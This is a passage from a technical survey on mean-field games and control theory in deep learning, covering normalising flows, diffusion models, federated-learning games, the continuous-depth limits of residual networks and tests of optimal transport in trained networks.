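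This objective is ill-posed because many flows achieve the same result. A standard normal distribution in the plane looks the same after any rotation, so the points can swirl at any speed on their way there without changing the loss. The Hamiltonian is also infinite unless p = 0, because with L = 0 it is the maximum of −p·v over all v. Zhang and Katsoulakis therefore limit the speed to some c and find that the best velocity is −c∇u/|∇u|, so every sample always moves at speed c. This makes the Hamiltonian finite but does not remove the ambiguity. If a flow reaches the normal distribution exactly, u is constant, so ∇u is zero and the formula gives no direction.

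*OT-Flow* (Onken, Wu Fung and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty of ½|v|² on movement. The backward equation for the value function u is then −∂u/∂t + ½|∇u|² = 0, the best velocity is −∇u, and each sample moves in a straight line at constant speed. The game formulation is useful in practice because the network only has to learn the scalar u(t, x), whose gradient gives the velocity, instead of every component of the velocity.

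The price also introduces a bias. Suppose that the data are single numbers, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and that T = 1. If b is the standard deviation at the end of the flow, the total cost is

½(b² − 1) − ln b + ½(2 − b)²,

which is lowest at b ≈ 1.37, not at 1. Run backward from the standard normal distribution, this flow would generate numbers with a standard deviation of about 1.46 instead of 2. Multiplying the KL term by 100 raises this to 1.99, so in practice the movement has to be cheap.

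Onken and colleagues also use the backward equation as a penalty. During training they add

∫_0^T | ∂u/∂t − ½|∇u|² | dt

along the path of each sample. The exact solution makes this zero, so the penalty does not change the optimum. It matters when the solver takes only a few time steps. In a test on a small mixture of normal distributions, models with few steps and no penalty performed poorly and their paths bent. More steps would also have solved the problem, but at a much higher computational cost.

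On five high-dimensional tasks, OT-Flow matched the quality of the best continuous normalising flows of the time. On average it needed a quarter of the weights and was 8 times faster in training and 24 times faster at inference. These gains come from several changes made together, including a new way to compute the divergence exactly, which by itself made training converge faster. The evidence for the HJB penalty in particular is therefore the small mixture test.

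Huang, Yu, Chen and Lai studied the same movement cost in 2022 in *Bridging mean-field games and normalizing flows with trajectory regularization*. According to Zhang and Katsoulakis, the network in that paper learns the map from one time step to the next instead of a velocity.

### Diffusion models, where the nonlinearity cancels

A score-based diffusion model learns to undo a process that gradually adds random noise to the training data until almost nothing else is left. It generates new data by running this process in reverse. In the simplest version, noise of strength 1 acts for a time T. Let η(s, x) be the density of the data after noise has acted for a time s, so that η(0, x) is the data density π(x). Time t now runs in the opposite direction to s, from noise to data.

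Zhang and Katsoulakis show that this model corresponds to 𝓜 = −∫ m_T log π dx, 𝓘 = 0 and L = ½|v|². The backward equation is

−∂u/∂t + ½|∇u|² − ½Δu = 0,  u(T, x) = −log π(x).

Now substitute u = −log h. The term ½|∇u|² becomes ½|∇h|²/h². The term −½Δu becomes ½Δh/h − ½|∇h|²/h², so the squared gradients cancel and what remains is linear:

∂h/∂t + ½Δh = 0,  h(T, x) = π(x).

Backward in time from T, this equation describes data spreading out under noise, so h(t, x) = η(T − t, x). The optimal velocity is v = −∇u = ∇log η(T − t, x), which statisticians call the score. Samples that start with density η(T, ·) end with exactly the density π. If the noising process also has a drift, the action cost needs an extra term.

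The earlier example with the final loss x²/2 and the feedback velocity −x/(2 − t) is a diffusion model. Up to a constant, x²/2 is minus the log of the standard normal density, and −x/(2 − t) is the score of a normal distribution with variance 2 − t.

The final condition −log π does not contain m, so one can again solve the equation for u alone. Zhang and Katsoulakis note that the problem is then ordinary stochastic control. The most successful models in the family are therefore ones in which the players do not interact. Zhang and Katsoulakis suggest by analogy that this is why these models train more easily. The noising process fixes the route between noise and data in advance, so a network only has to fit a known target by least squares. Training a normalising flow is more like aiming a gun by trial and error, because one has to guess a velocity field, see where the samples land and correct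 it.

The probability flow can also generate the same sequence of densities without noise. The density then reappears as an interaction cost.

| Model | Terminal cost | Interaction cost | Action cost | Noise | Does m enter the equation for u? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous normalising flow | KL(m_T \| γ) | None | None | No | Yes, at time T |
| OT-Flow | KL(m_T \| γ) | None | ½\|v\|² | No | Yes, at time T |
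| Diffusion model | −∫ m_T log π dx | None | ½\|v\|² | Yes | No |
| Probability flow | −½∫ m_T log π dx | ⅛∫ m \|∇log m\|² dx | ½\|v\|² | No | Yes, throughout |

The last two rows are for a noising process of strength 1 without drift.

### Tests of the HJB penalty and of new costs

Zhang and Katsoulakis tested an HJB penalty on a diffusion model of points in the plane. The target was a checkerboard, which is hard for diffusion models because its density has gaps and sharp edges. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units and trained on 100,000 batches of 64 points. The network learned the score rather than u, so the penalty used the gradient of the HJB equation, plus a term for the condition at the data end.

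With both parts of the penalty, the edges of the squares became sharper, but too many points gathered on them. A smaller weight on the end condition reduced this crowding. With the equation alone, the result could be worse than with no penalty, because a score of zero everywhere satisfies the equation. The authors judged the pictures by eye, gave no quality score and called the study preliminary. The end-condition term adds more of the standard training loss where the data are free of noise, so the sharper edges may have little to do with the HJB equation.

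More recent work has not provided a large-scale test. *All in One* (Zhao and Chen, 2026) puts twelve models into one software library, in which the user specifies only the three costs and the noise. Its experiments use only two target distributions, both two-dimensional. Zhao and Chen also designed a new model, DI-Flow, by asking a language model for a cost that would keep samples from crowding together. DI-Flow adds a term proportional to log m to OT-Flow's cost, with m estimated from the current batch. It had the best likelihood among the noise-free models on a ring of normal clusters.

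This may not carry over to images. The estimate replaces each point with a bump whose width, relative to the spread of the data, is n^(−1/(d+4)) for n points in d dimensions. With batches of 512 points, the relative width is 0.35 in two dimensions but 0.99 for images with 784 pixels, where the bumps blur nearly everything together.

Yu and colleagues go beyond two dimensions with a solver that they apply to translating one kind of image into another. It alternates between moving a set of particles to lower their cost and training a network to match the particles' velocities. Where paths cross, the network learns the average velocity, so the paths no longer cross, which lowers the cost of the movement without changing the densities. They prove that the solver converges to a stationary point when the costs do not depend on the population. Their work is evidence that such problems can be solved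 in high dimensions, but it does not show that the HJB equation improves the standard models.

### The optimum is not the training run

The equations in this section describe the velocity field that minimises the objective. The variable t is time along a sample's path, not training time. The equations do not imply that gradient descent finds this field.

For diffusion models the difference is large. A training set consists of N examples x_1, …, x_N, so if it takes the place of π, the exact optimum for the simple model above is

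v(t, x) = Σ_i w_i (x_i − x)/(T − t),  with w_i proportional to exp(−|x − x_i|²/(2(T − t))).

Near the end, almost all the weight falls on the nearest training example, and the sample moves straight to it. A model that fully minimized its training loss would therefore only copy its training data. The HJB penalty could not prevent this, because the copying solution satisfies the HJB equation exactly.

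Useful diffusion models generate new images because their networks do not learn this field exactly. *A PDE Perspective on Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) calls this effect implicit regularisation by the neural network. The effect depends on the architecture and the course of training, which the mean-field game leaves out. Zhang and Katsoulakis make the more modest claim that the framework is a way to state well-posed objectives, and they warn that a model built this way need not perform well.

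### Federated learning, where the players are real

Some training involves separate parties with their own interests, unlike samples and neurons, which are players only in a loose sense. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared network without handing over their data. Each client trains a copy of the network on its own data and sends the trained copy to a server, which averages the copies and returns the average.

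Mehrjou (2021), in *Federated Learning as a Mean-Field Game*, takes the weights w of a client's network as its state and its step sizes as its control. In continuous training time, and with the sign for descent, the client follows

dw = −(Λ_t g_t + ḡ_t) dt + σ dW,

where g_t is the client's own gradient, ḡ_t is the average gradient of all clients, and the diagonal matrix Λ_t sets a separate step size for every weight. The cost is the loss on the combined data of all clients, throughout training and at the end. In equilibrium no client can gain by changing its own schedule of step sizes. Unlike the models of images, this one has an HJB equation in training time. Mehrjou did not solve it or run any experiments, and no client could compute the cost, because nobody holds the combined data.

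In a simple model of selfish clients, each of N clients protects its privacy by adding noise of variance q to its update. The noise raises the error of the shared network by the sum of all the variances divided by N², and each client also has a privacy loss of β/q. A client that considers only itself minimises q/N² + β/q and chooses q = N√β. When every client does this, the added error is √β however many clients take part. A planner who minimises the clients' combined loss would choose q = √(βN), which gives an added error of √(β/N). With β = 1 and 10,000 clients, the total loss per client is about 1 in equilibrium and 0.02 under the planner. The equilibrium is worse because, as in Pigou's traffic example, each client ignores the harm it does to the others.

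Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent Privacy Game in Federated Learning*, build a fuller model, in which the noise acts on the client's own data and so affects its own training loss. A client chooses the noise level ε, and β again measures how much it cares about privacy. The system has one HJB equation and one Fokker-Planck equation for every value of β. At each state, the client minimises βδ(ε) + cε, where c is the price of extra noise and δ, the risk of a privacy breach, falls exponentially as ε grows. The solution is a constant plus a multiple of ln β. Clients who care more about privacy therefore add more noise, but each doubling of β adds only the same fixed amount. (The paper at one point describes ε as falling with β, which contradicts this formula.)

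Zhao and Chen's experiments do not support the model. On a logistic-regression task, accuracy was 46%, compared with 50% for the usual method of adding noise to gradients. On MNIST it was 9.4%, about what guessing would give. The bound on δ was 1 on MNIST, which guarantees no privacy. They explain that the noise overwhelmed the gradients in the larger network.

*MEMOA* (Yang, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) has better results for a narrower problem. Its clients forecast a time series together. Each has a fixed network with random weights and adjusts only the output layer, minimizing a cost that combines its forecasting error, its distance from the average forecast and the size of the adjustment. Since the costs are quadratic, the backward equation reduces to a recursion for a few matrices. Computing the exact equilibrium for N clients takes work that grows roughly as N^2.4, and an earlier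 version took an hour for five clients. In the mean-field version, each client needs only its own forecast and a predicted path for the average. Yang and colleagues prove that the average forecasts under the exact and mean-field policies converge to each other as N grows.

They compared the mean-field policy with a greedy one, in which each client fits its recent errors and ignores the game. The table gives the number of series, out of seven, on which the mean-field policy had the lower error, averaged over three runs.

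| Clients' networks | Number of clients | Combined forecast | Worst client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 100 | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Random features | 500 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Echo-state (with memory) | 100 | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Echo-state (with memory) | 500 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

The worst client could gain a lot. With 100 random-feature clients and exchange-rate data, its error was 0.025 instead of 0.72. However, the greedy policy has no term that pulls the forecasts together, and such a pull would help the worst client even without a game. In theory, the mean-field approximation also improves as the number of clients grows, but with echo-state networks the worst client's advantage had disappeared with 500 clients. A direct test would compare the policy with the exact equilibrium for a moderate number of clients, or observe what real clients choose when they can set their own noise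 or step sizes.

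## Tests of the continuous-depth, many-neuron limit

The Mean ODE has infinitely many layers, each with infinitely many neurons, whereas ResNet-101, a widely used image network, has 23 residual layers in its longest stage. Theorems about the Mean ODE therefore matter in practice only if finite networks behave much like it after training. The first tests compared the weights of neighbouring layers, because a network is close to a neural ODE if those weights are nearly equal. Networks with random starting weights usually fail this test, but more recent work shows that they can still follow a Mean ODE.

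### The gap between a network and its differential equation

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, gave the residual network an explicit step size:

x_{l+1} = x_l + (1/L) f(x_l, θ_l).

To compare it with a differential equation, one has to decide what the velocity is between two layers. One can interpolate the weights θ_l, or the functions f(·, θ_l) themselves. Let v(t, x) be the resulting velocity and Λ its Lipschitz constant in x. At every layer, the network's state is then at most

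C (e^Λ − 1)/(2ΛL)

away from the exact solution, where C is the largest value of |∂v/∂t + (∇_x v) v|. This quantity is the acceleration of an input on its way through the network.

The bound C/L shrinks with depth only if C grows more slowly than L. If the weights of neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount, the velocity changes by a fixed amount over a depth of 1/L, so its derivative ∂v/∂t is of order L. C then grows in proportion to L, and the bound stays the same as layers are added.

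In one of the paper's examples, f = θ² and the weights alternate between +1 and −1 from layer to layer. Each of the L layers moves the state by 1/L, so an input at 0 ends at 1. If the weights are interpolated linearly, they pass through zero between each pair of layers and the average of θ² is 1/3, so the differential equation ends at 1/3. The gap is therefore 2/3 at every depth. Interpolating f instead gives a velocity of 1 everywhere and no gap, so the size of the gap depends on which interpolation defines the differential equation.

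Trained networks can also deviate from the differential equation. Sander and colleagues trained 300-layer networks on two functions. The paths of the inputs were smooth and did not cross for x²/2, but they crossed for −x²/2, which the paths of a neural ODE cannot do.

When the layers have no nonlinearity, f(x, θ) = θx, the network converges to a neural ODE at the rate 1/L if the weights of neighbouring layers start within order 1/L of each other. Neighbouring layers have almost the same state and adjoint, so gradient descent changes their weights in almost the same way, and the weights stay that close however long training lasts. The proof needs small starting weights and a small starting loss.

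Standard residual networks do not have the factor 1/L. Sander and colleagues trained ResNet-101 with and without it, using the same settings, on CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. The table gives the test accuracy.

| Data | Standard ResNet-101 | With the factor 1/L |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet | 77.8% | 77.9% |

For a network of given depth the factor is a constant, and trainable weights can grow to offset it. The table therefore shows that the factor does no harm at this depth, not that the trained network follows a differential equation. When all layers of a stage had to share the same weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell at large depth without the factor, but deep networks still worked well with it.

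A neural ODE can run backward from its output, so backpropagation need not store the intermediate states. Sander and colleagues tried this on residual networks, recomputing each state from the next one with x_l ≈ x_{l+1} − (1/L) f(x_{l+1}, θ_l). The method failed on ImageNet when they applied it to the 23-layer stage of ResNet-101. It worked on much deeper networks that started from shared weights. With 100 layers per stage, further training with separate weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.1% to 75.1%. This is weak evidence that the networks behave like a neural ODE, because the error in the recomputed states depends on the size of each layer's contribution and not on whether the weights vary smoothly from layer to layer.

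### Smooth and rough weights after training

Cont, Rossier and Xu (2023), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks*, looked directly at the trained weights. Their fully connected layers compute

x_{l+1} = x_l + δ_l σ(A_l x_l + b_l),

where the number δ_l is trainable too. (The tanh networks use a single δ for all layers.) A neural ODE limit requires δ to shrink like 1/L while A and b approach smooth functions of depth. The networks had up to 10,321 layers, which was affordable because the states were short: 10 numbers in an artificial task and 25 in a compressed version of MNIST. A separate experiment used convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. For each depth, Cont and colleagues rescaled the weights by a power of L and measured the largest difference between neighbouring layers.

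| Layers | Depths | Largest difference between neighbours | Apparent form of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh | Up to 10,321 | Shrinks like 1/√L | A smooth curve |
| Fully connected, ReLU | Up to 10,321 | Grows | A smooth trend plus noise |
| Convolutional, ReLU | 8 to 121 | Does not vanish | Large in only a few layers |

The tanh networks became smooth although the training had no penalty that favoured smoothness. In the ReLU networks, only the running sum of the weights converged as the depth grew, and its limit was an irregular curve like the path of a random walk. When Cont and colleagues removed the noise and kept only the trend, the loss of the tanh networks did not change, but that of the ReLU networks rose about tenfold.

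Even the smooth case is not a neural ODE of the usual kind. In the tanh networks δ shrank only like L^(−0.7), while the weights shrank like L^(−0.2) on the artificial task and L^(−0.3) on MNIST. The exponents depended on the learning rate, but their sum stayed near 1. As the weights shrink, so does the argument of tanh, and tanh z is nearly z when z is small. Cont and colleagues prove that when the weights shrink at all, and the two exponents add up to 1, the limit is

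dx/dt = A(t)x + b(t).

The nonlinearity has disappeared, so an infinitely deep network of this kind could only apply a linear map and a shift to its input. Convergence is slow, though, since L^(0.3) is only about 16 at 10,321 layers.

The convolutional networks are the closest to those engineers use, except that they lack batch normalisation. They fit neither a smooth curve nor a random walk. The table lists their CIFAR-10 test errors at six of the fifteen depths.

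| Depth | Test error |
|---|---|
| 8 | 6.64% |
| 14 | 5.98% |
| 28 | 7.03% |
| 50 | 6.32% |
| 100 | 6.20% |
| 121 | 6.37% |

Apart from the outlier at 28 layers, the error hardly changes beyond 14. This is consistent with a few layers accounting for most of the change to the input, in which case adding layers would not bring the network closer to any continuous flow.

The starting weights matter as well. In *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks towards Neural ODEs*, Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023) start every layer with the same random inner weights and with outer weights of zero (a "weight-tied" start). They assume a smooth activation, a residual factor of 1/L, where L is the number of layers, and gradients capped at a maximum size ("clipped"). They prove that the weights of neighbouring layers then stay within K/L of each other up to any fixed training time S, so the network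 still converges to a neural ODE as it gets deeper. K grows exponentially with S in the proof, but the differences grew much more slowly in their experiments on artificial data. If the layers are wide enough for the number of examples and the targets are small, the result extends to unlimited training time, and the limiting network fits the training data exactly.

Marion and colleagues then trained convolutional networks with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, comparing the tied start with the usual independent one. They judged smoothness by eye from plots of the weights across layers. GELU is a smooth approximation of ReLU, and "identity" means no nonlinear activation. The accuracies are medians of five runs, with the interquartile range.

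| Activation | Starting weights | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Smooth after training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Tied | 56.5 ± 0.1 | 59.8 ± 0.7 | Yes |
| Identity | Independent | 56.1 ± 0.3 | 59.6 ± 0.7 | No |
| GELU | Tied | 80.5 ± 0.7 | 79.9 ± 0.2 | Yes |
| GELU | Independent | 89.8 ± 0.5 | 85.7 ± 0.1 | No |
| ReLU | Tied | 97.4 ± 0.6 | 88.1 ± 0.1 | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 98.4 ± 0.1 | 88.4 ± 0.5 | No |

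The most accurate networks are all rough, but smoothness and accuracy clearly change together only in the GELU pair, where the smooth network also fitted the training data less well. Starting every layer with the same weights may itself be what hurts the smooth network, since every layer then begins with the same random features. With ReLU, weights that started equal did not stay smooth, and Marion and colleagues prove in a simple setting that training with ReLU destroys smoothness.

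They conclude that the networks with independent starts do not discretise a neural ODE. This is correct for a neural ODE with a single weight vector at each depth, but the networks may still follow a Mean ODE, which does not require neighbouring layers to be similar.

### Rough weights, smooth averages

Suppose that each of L layers moves a one-dimensional state by (1 + 3ξ_l)/L, where ξ_l is +1 or −1 at random. About half of the layers move the state right by 4/L and the rest move it left by 2/L, so a plot of the moves against depth looks like noise. But after all L layers, the state has moved by 1 plus a random error of about 3/√L. With 10,000 layers the error is about 0.03, and the path is close to a straight line.

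Chizat (2026), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proves that trained networks average out their randomness in the same way. Let every layer have M neurons (called n in earlier sections), so that

x_{l+1} = x_l + (1/(LM)) Σ_j φ(x_l, a_{j,l}),

and let all the starting weights be independent draws from one distribution. Earlier proofs reached the Mean ODE by letting both L and M go to infinity. The state has a fixed length D in those proofs, which is unrealistic because M is usually comparable to D in practice. Chizat shows that L → ∞ is enough, even if each layer has a single neuron. After a fixed number of gradient steps, the difference between the network and its Mean ODE is, with high probability, at most a constant times

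1/L + 1/√(LM).

The first term is the usual error from taking finite steps in depth. The second is the error from averaging over a sample of LM neurons instead of the full distribution. The state changes by only about 1/L per layer, so neurons in neighbouring layers act on nearly the same state and count towards the same average. Chizat calls LM the effective width.

Ding and colleagues had earlier proved a bound of order 1/L + 1/√M. The table compares the two bounds for a 100-layer network, with all constants set to 1 except in the last column.

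| Neurons per layer | 1/L | 1/√(LM) | Chizat's bound | Earlier bound | Chizat's bound with fitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.004 |

Once M is larger than L, adding neurons hardly brings the network closer to its limit, because the depth error dominates. Chizat compares this with stochastic gradient descent, where 1/L corresponds to the step size and M to the batch size. For a fixed product LM, wider layers do not bring the network closer to its limit, but they allow more of the computation to run in parallel.

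Chizat first considers an ideal network whose neurons are independent samples from the exact Mean ODE after k training steps. Its forward pass is a numerical simulation with random sampling, for which the error 1/L + 1/√(LM) is classical. A real network's neurons are independent only at the start, because each gradient step uses states and adjoints that depend on all of them. Chizat couples each real neuron to an ideal one with the same starting weights and shows, one training step at a time, that the two stay close. Each step adds only the ideal network's sampling error, but earlier errors can grow from step to step.

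The argument also explains why the individual weights look rough. In the limit, a neuron's trained weights depend on its random starting weights and its depth t, and they vary smoothly with t when the starting weights are fixed. The roughness therefore comes from the random start. Chizat illustrated this by giving one neuron in every layer the same starting weights. After training, these neurons' weights formed a smooth curve across the layers.

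In the example with weights +1 and −1 and f = θ², the matching Mean ODE has half its mass on each weight at every depth. Its velocity is 1, and its solution ends at 1, as the network does. Interpolating the weights gave the wrong answer because a layer with the average weight does not compute the average of the layers' outputs.

This makes the smoothness tests harder to interpret. A rough GELU network like the one on CIFAR-10 could still be close to a Mean ODE, because it has the factor 1/L and an independent initialisation. A direct test would compare its output with that of much deeper networks, but the accuracy table doesn't include this comparison. Batch normalisation would also take the experiment outside Chizat's theorem.

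His own experiments make the direct comparison, but on a very small scale. The training set consists of ten random inputs with ten random targets, each a list of ten numbers drawn from a normal distribution, so there is no pattern to learn. The layers use tanh. A network with 1,000 layers and 1,000 neurons per layer stands in for the Mean ODE. After 100 gradient steps, when the loss was close to zero, the average difference between the outputs matched

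0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM),

with both constants adjusted by hand. The match held even for M = 1. The weights moved by an amount that did not shrink with depth, so the networks were really learning new features. The experiment is good evidence that the rates are right, but says little about how large the constants would be for a network trained on images or text.

The general theorem assumes that φ and its derivatives are Lipschitz in the state and the weights, which excludes the standard neuron u tanh(w·x + b). A second theorem covers this type of neuron (without the bias b) for smooth activations, if the training algorithm clips the gradients. Its bound also gives the dependence on the length of the state:

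1/L + √(D/(LM)).

Chizat tested this formula on 2,100 small networks with up to 200 layers, 200 neurons per layer and states of up to 100 numbers. The errors agreed well with the formula as long as D was not much larger than LM. When D was much larger, the errors could compound from layer to layer and become far larger.

### Networks that grow in every direction

Larger models usually have longer states as well as more layers, so a limit with fixed D is only part of the story. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, let D grow too. This adds a term, and the error after a fixed number of steps becomes of order

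1/L + √(D/(LM)) + 1/√D.

For a network with L = 100, D = 1,000 and M = 4,000, the three terms are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.03. When M is four times D, the middle term is 1/(2√L), which depends only on depth. Chaintron and colleagues note that the Llama 3 language models have M between three and four times D, and that D/(LM) falls as the models get larger. Their theorem requires D to be at most a fixed multiple of M, which these models also satisfy.

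The bound implies that, for a given number P of weights, the best shape has D growing like P^(1/3) and LM like P^(2/3). The error then shrinks like P^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many weights. For the network's output, rather than its internal states, Chaintron and colleagues conjecture that the middle term is D/(LM), without the square root. The best widths M and D would then grow like the square of the depth, and halving the error would take 32 times as many weights. They tested the rates on ten random examples with 50-layer networks, after 15 gradient steps. The measurements of the internal states fitted the theorem and those of the output fitted the conjecture, after they again adjusted the constants by hand.

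*Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, by Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, from the same year, simplifies the limit. Earlier descriptions of very large networks use equations in which every training step depends on the whole history of training. In this paper, the limit is ordinary gradient descent on a Mean ODE whose neurons start with normally distributed weights.

Rotating the state space does not change the distribution of the initial weights, the hidden state interacts with the weights only through projections, and the untrained layers contribute zero on average. The state of the Mean ODE therefore stays in the subspace spanned by the input and output maps. For d_in inputs and d_out outputs, a Mean ODE with a state of dimension d_in + d_out is enough. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and ten classes, that dimension is 794, however large the network's hidden-state dimension D is.

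The new theorem also replaces the old condition on D. It requires only that D be much smaller than LM, up to logarithmic factors, and so allows M = 1 even when D is large. (Chaintron and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, found the argument for this step in one prompt.) The bound does not depend on the number of training examples either. In place of 1/√D it has the term

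min_r [ (Σ_{j>r} λ_j)^(1/2) + √(r/D) ],

where λ_1, λ_2, … are the variances of the inputs and the initial output map along their principal directions, from largest to smallest. If almost all of the variation lies in r = 10 directions and D = 1,000, the term is about 0.1. A network thus needs a state much longer than the number of important directions in its data, which can be far fewer than the number of pixels.

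All of these results, from Chizat's first theorem on, cover a fixed number K of gradient steps as the network grows, not a fixed network trained for longer and longer. The constants may grow exponentially in K or faster, and the newest bound also multiplies √(D/(LM)) by τ^((K+2)/2), where τ is the logarithm of a quantity proportional to (K + 1)L²M/δ and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For L = M = K = 100 and δ = 0.01, with the unknown constant set to 1, τ is about 23 and the factor exceeds 10^69. Chizat's measured errors after 100 steps were tiny by comparison, so the bound is very pessimistic. It gives no guarantee for a training run of many thousands of steps. The earlier results with no limit on training time, for linear layers or for wide layers with tied starts, need special starting conditions.

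Closeness to a Mean ODE also does not imply the convergence guarantees from relaxed control theory. Most of those guarantees rely on noise and an entropy penalty, and the limit here is plain gradient descent without either.

### How the residual scale decides the limit

In the example with random pushes, each layer contributed an amount of order 1/L. If the contributions instead have size 1/√L, their random parts add up to about √L · (1/√L) = 1 however large L is, so the noise does not average out. The state follows a random path, and the limit is an SDE instead of an ODE.

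The scale also determines how much each layer learns. During training the layers change in a coordinated way, so their effects add up without cancelling. At the scale 1/L, each layer's weights must change by order 1 to change the output by order 1. At the scale 1/√L, a change of order 1/√L in each layer is enough, and a larger one would make the output explode. A neuron whose weights barely move responds almost linearly to the change, so its nonlinear dependence on its own weights no longer matters, although the whole network is still nonlinear in its input.

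Chizat describes the range between these cases with a multiplier α, which makes the residual scale α/(LM). The average output of the starting weights must be zero, because α would otherwise amplify it.

| Residual scale | Movement of each neuron's weights | Limit as L → ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(LM) | Of order 1 | Mean ODE |
| α/(LM), with α large but much smaller than √(LM) | Of order 1/α | An ODE that is linear in the changes of the weights |
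| 1/√(LM) | Of order 1/√(LM) | An SDE |

He calls the middle case the lazy ODE regime. If a_0 denotes a neuron's starting weights and ζ_t the change in them at depth t, multiplied by α, the velocity is 𝔼[∇_aφ(x, a_0) ζ_t]. The distribution of the neurons stays at its starting point, and only the small corrections ζ_t remain to be chosen. The error of this approximation is of order

1/α + 1/L + α/√(LM).

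For L = M = 100, with the constants set to 1, the estimated error relative to the lazy limit is smallest near α = 10, where it is 0.21. This is about ten times the estimate of 0.02 for the Mean ODE at α = 1, so a network of this size can be close to the Mean ODE without being close to the lazy limit.

The ReLU networks of Cont and colleagues seem to belong to the last row. The sum of the squares of their scaled weights stayed bounded as L grew, as expected if the weights are random steps of size 1/√L. In that case the noise in the weights matters even in the limit, which fits the tenfold rise in loss when Cont and colleagues removed it. The match is only suggestive, because their SDE theorem assumes a smooth activation.

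*Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) studies the 1/√L case during training, for layers without a nonlinearity. After one gradient step, each layer is its initial random matrix times 1/√L, plus a correction of order 1/L. In the limit, the random matrices become the noise of an SDE and the corrections become its drift. With clipped gradients and any fixed number of steps, the output converges to the same limit whether the width or the depth grows first, with an error of order 1/√n + 1/√L for layers of width n. Without clipping, rare extreme initial weights make the mean square of the output after a single step go to infinity with depth at every fixed width. Chizat suspects that similar rare divergence occurs in the Mean ODE case, which is why his bounds hold with high probability and not on average.

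When the length of the state grows too, the border of the lazy regime moves. Let S be the typical size of a neuron's starting outer weights, so that the residual scale is S/(LM). The gradient for the inner weights is proportional to the projection of the outer weights on the adjoint, which has size S/√D after normalisation. The loss then falls at a rate proportional to the learning rate times S²/D, so the learning rate can be at most about D/S² before training becomes unstable. At this learning rate the inner weights move by about (D/S²) · (S/√D) = √D/S. They barely move if S is much larger than √D. If S is much smaller, the network behaves as if the outer weights had started at zero, and two neurons in the same layer with equal inner weights can no longer develop differently. The scale

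√D/(LM)

is therefore the largest at which the layers still learn fully, and also the one that keeps the most variety among neurons.

If M is proportional to D, this scale is of order 1/(L√D). Dey and colleagues had proposed the same scale in 2025 for training language models, as part of CompleteP, a set of rules for adjusting a model's settings as it grows. According to Chizat, their experiments suggest that the 1/√L scale, with its nearly linear layers, may be worse in practice. They also found that Transformers at the 1/L scale can reach optimal performance in large-scale language modelling, even though in the limit such a network begins as the identity map, with layers that do nothing, and everything it computes comes from training.

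These experiments are by far the closest to current practice, and they support choosing the regime in which the Mean ODE is the right limit. But they measure how well models perform under different scaling rules, not how far a model is from its Mean ODE. A rule can work well for a model that is still far from the limit, just as the rule for scaling step sizes with batch size can work when the SDE model of training fails. One could test the distance by training the same language model at several depths, with matching starting weights, and checking whether the differences between their outputs shrink at the predicted rate over a full training run.

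## Tests of optimality in trained networks and in control-based training

A network can be close to its continuous limit and still be a poor solution to the control problem, because gradient descent may stop at weights that are far from optimal. Some researchers test for optimality by measuring how data move through trained networks and comparing this with the optimal movement. Others train networks by solving Pontryagin's equations and compare the results with those of gradient descent.

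### Why a price on movement predicts straight lines

Let depth time run from 0 to 1, and let the running cost be the squared speed |v|². An input that starts at x and ends at z has an average velocity of z − x. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so

∫_0^1 |v_t|² dt ≥ |z − x|²,

with equality only if the velocity never changes. For a given destination, the cheapest path is therefore a straight line at constant speed.

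The total cost also depends on which input goes where. Suppose inputs at 0 and 1 must end at 2 and 3, in either order. Sending 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 has an average cost of 4, while sending 0 to 3 and 1 to 2 has an average cost of 5, even though all paths are straight in both cases. The lowest average over all pairings is the square of W_2, the Wasserstein distance with squared-distance cost. Benamou and Brenier proved that the minimum cost of a flow between two distributions equals this value. A flow that achieves it follows a Wasserstein geodesic, the shortest route from one distribution to the other. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) points out that straightness is a property of individual paths, while optimal transport also depends on the pairing.

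Ordinary training has a penalty on the weights and none on movement. Gai and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space*, connect the two with an inequality. For a residual block with two weight matrices and ReLU activations, the average squared movement is at most

¼ (|W_1|² + |W_2|²)² · 𝔼|x|².

Weight decay therefore limits the energy of the movement as long as the weights and states stay bounded. They conclude that weight decay biases residual networks towards geodesics.

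The inequality gives only an upper bound on the energy, and minimising that bound need not minimise the energy. For example, suppose a network with state (x_1, x_2) and velocity (w_1x_1, w_2x_2) has to move the point (1, 1) to (2, ½). A squared penalty on the weights is lowest when they are constant, with w_1 = ln 2 and w_2 = −ln 2. The point then travels along the hyperbola x_1x_2 = 1, on a path that is about 1% longer than the straight line and takes 4% more energy. An optimal solution of the weight-penalised problem can therefore fail a strict test for geodesics, and a network that passes the test need not be optimal for the cost on which it was trained.

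### Two scores for image networks

Gai and Zhang measured both properties of a geodesic. Their line-shape score rescales every step of an input's path to length 1. It then divides the number of steps, n, by the distance between the two ends of the rescaled path. A straight path scores 1. If c is the average cosine of the angle between two different steps, the score is

√( n / (1 + (n − 1)c) ),

so steps in unrelated directions, with c = 0, score about √n. The optimal transport score compares the network's outputs with the cheapest pairing of the same inputs and outputs. It is the share of inputs that the cheapest pairing sends to the same output as the network does.

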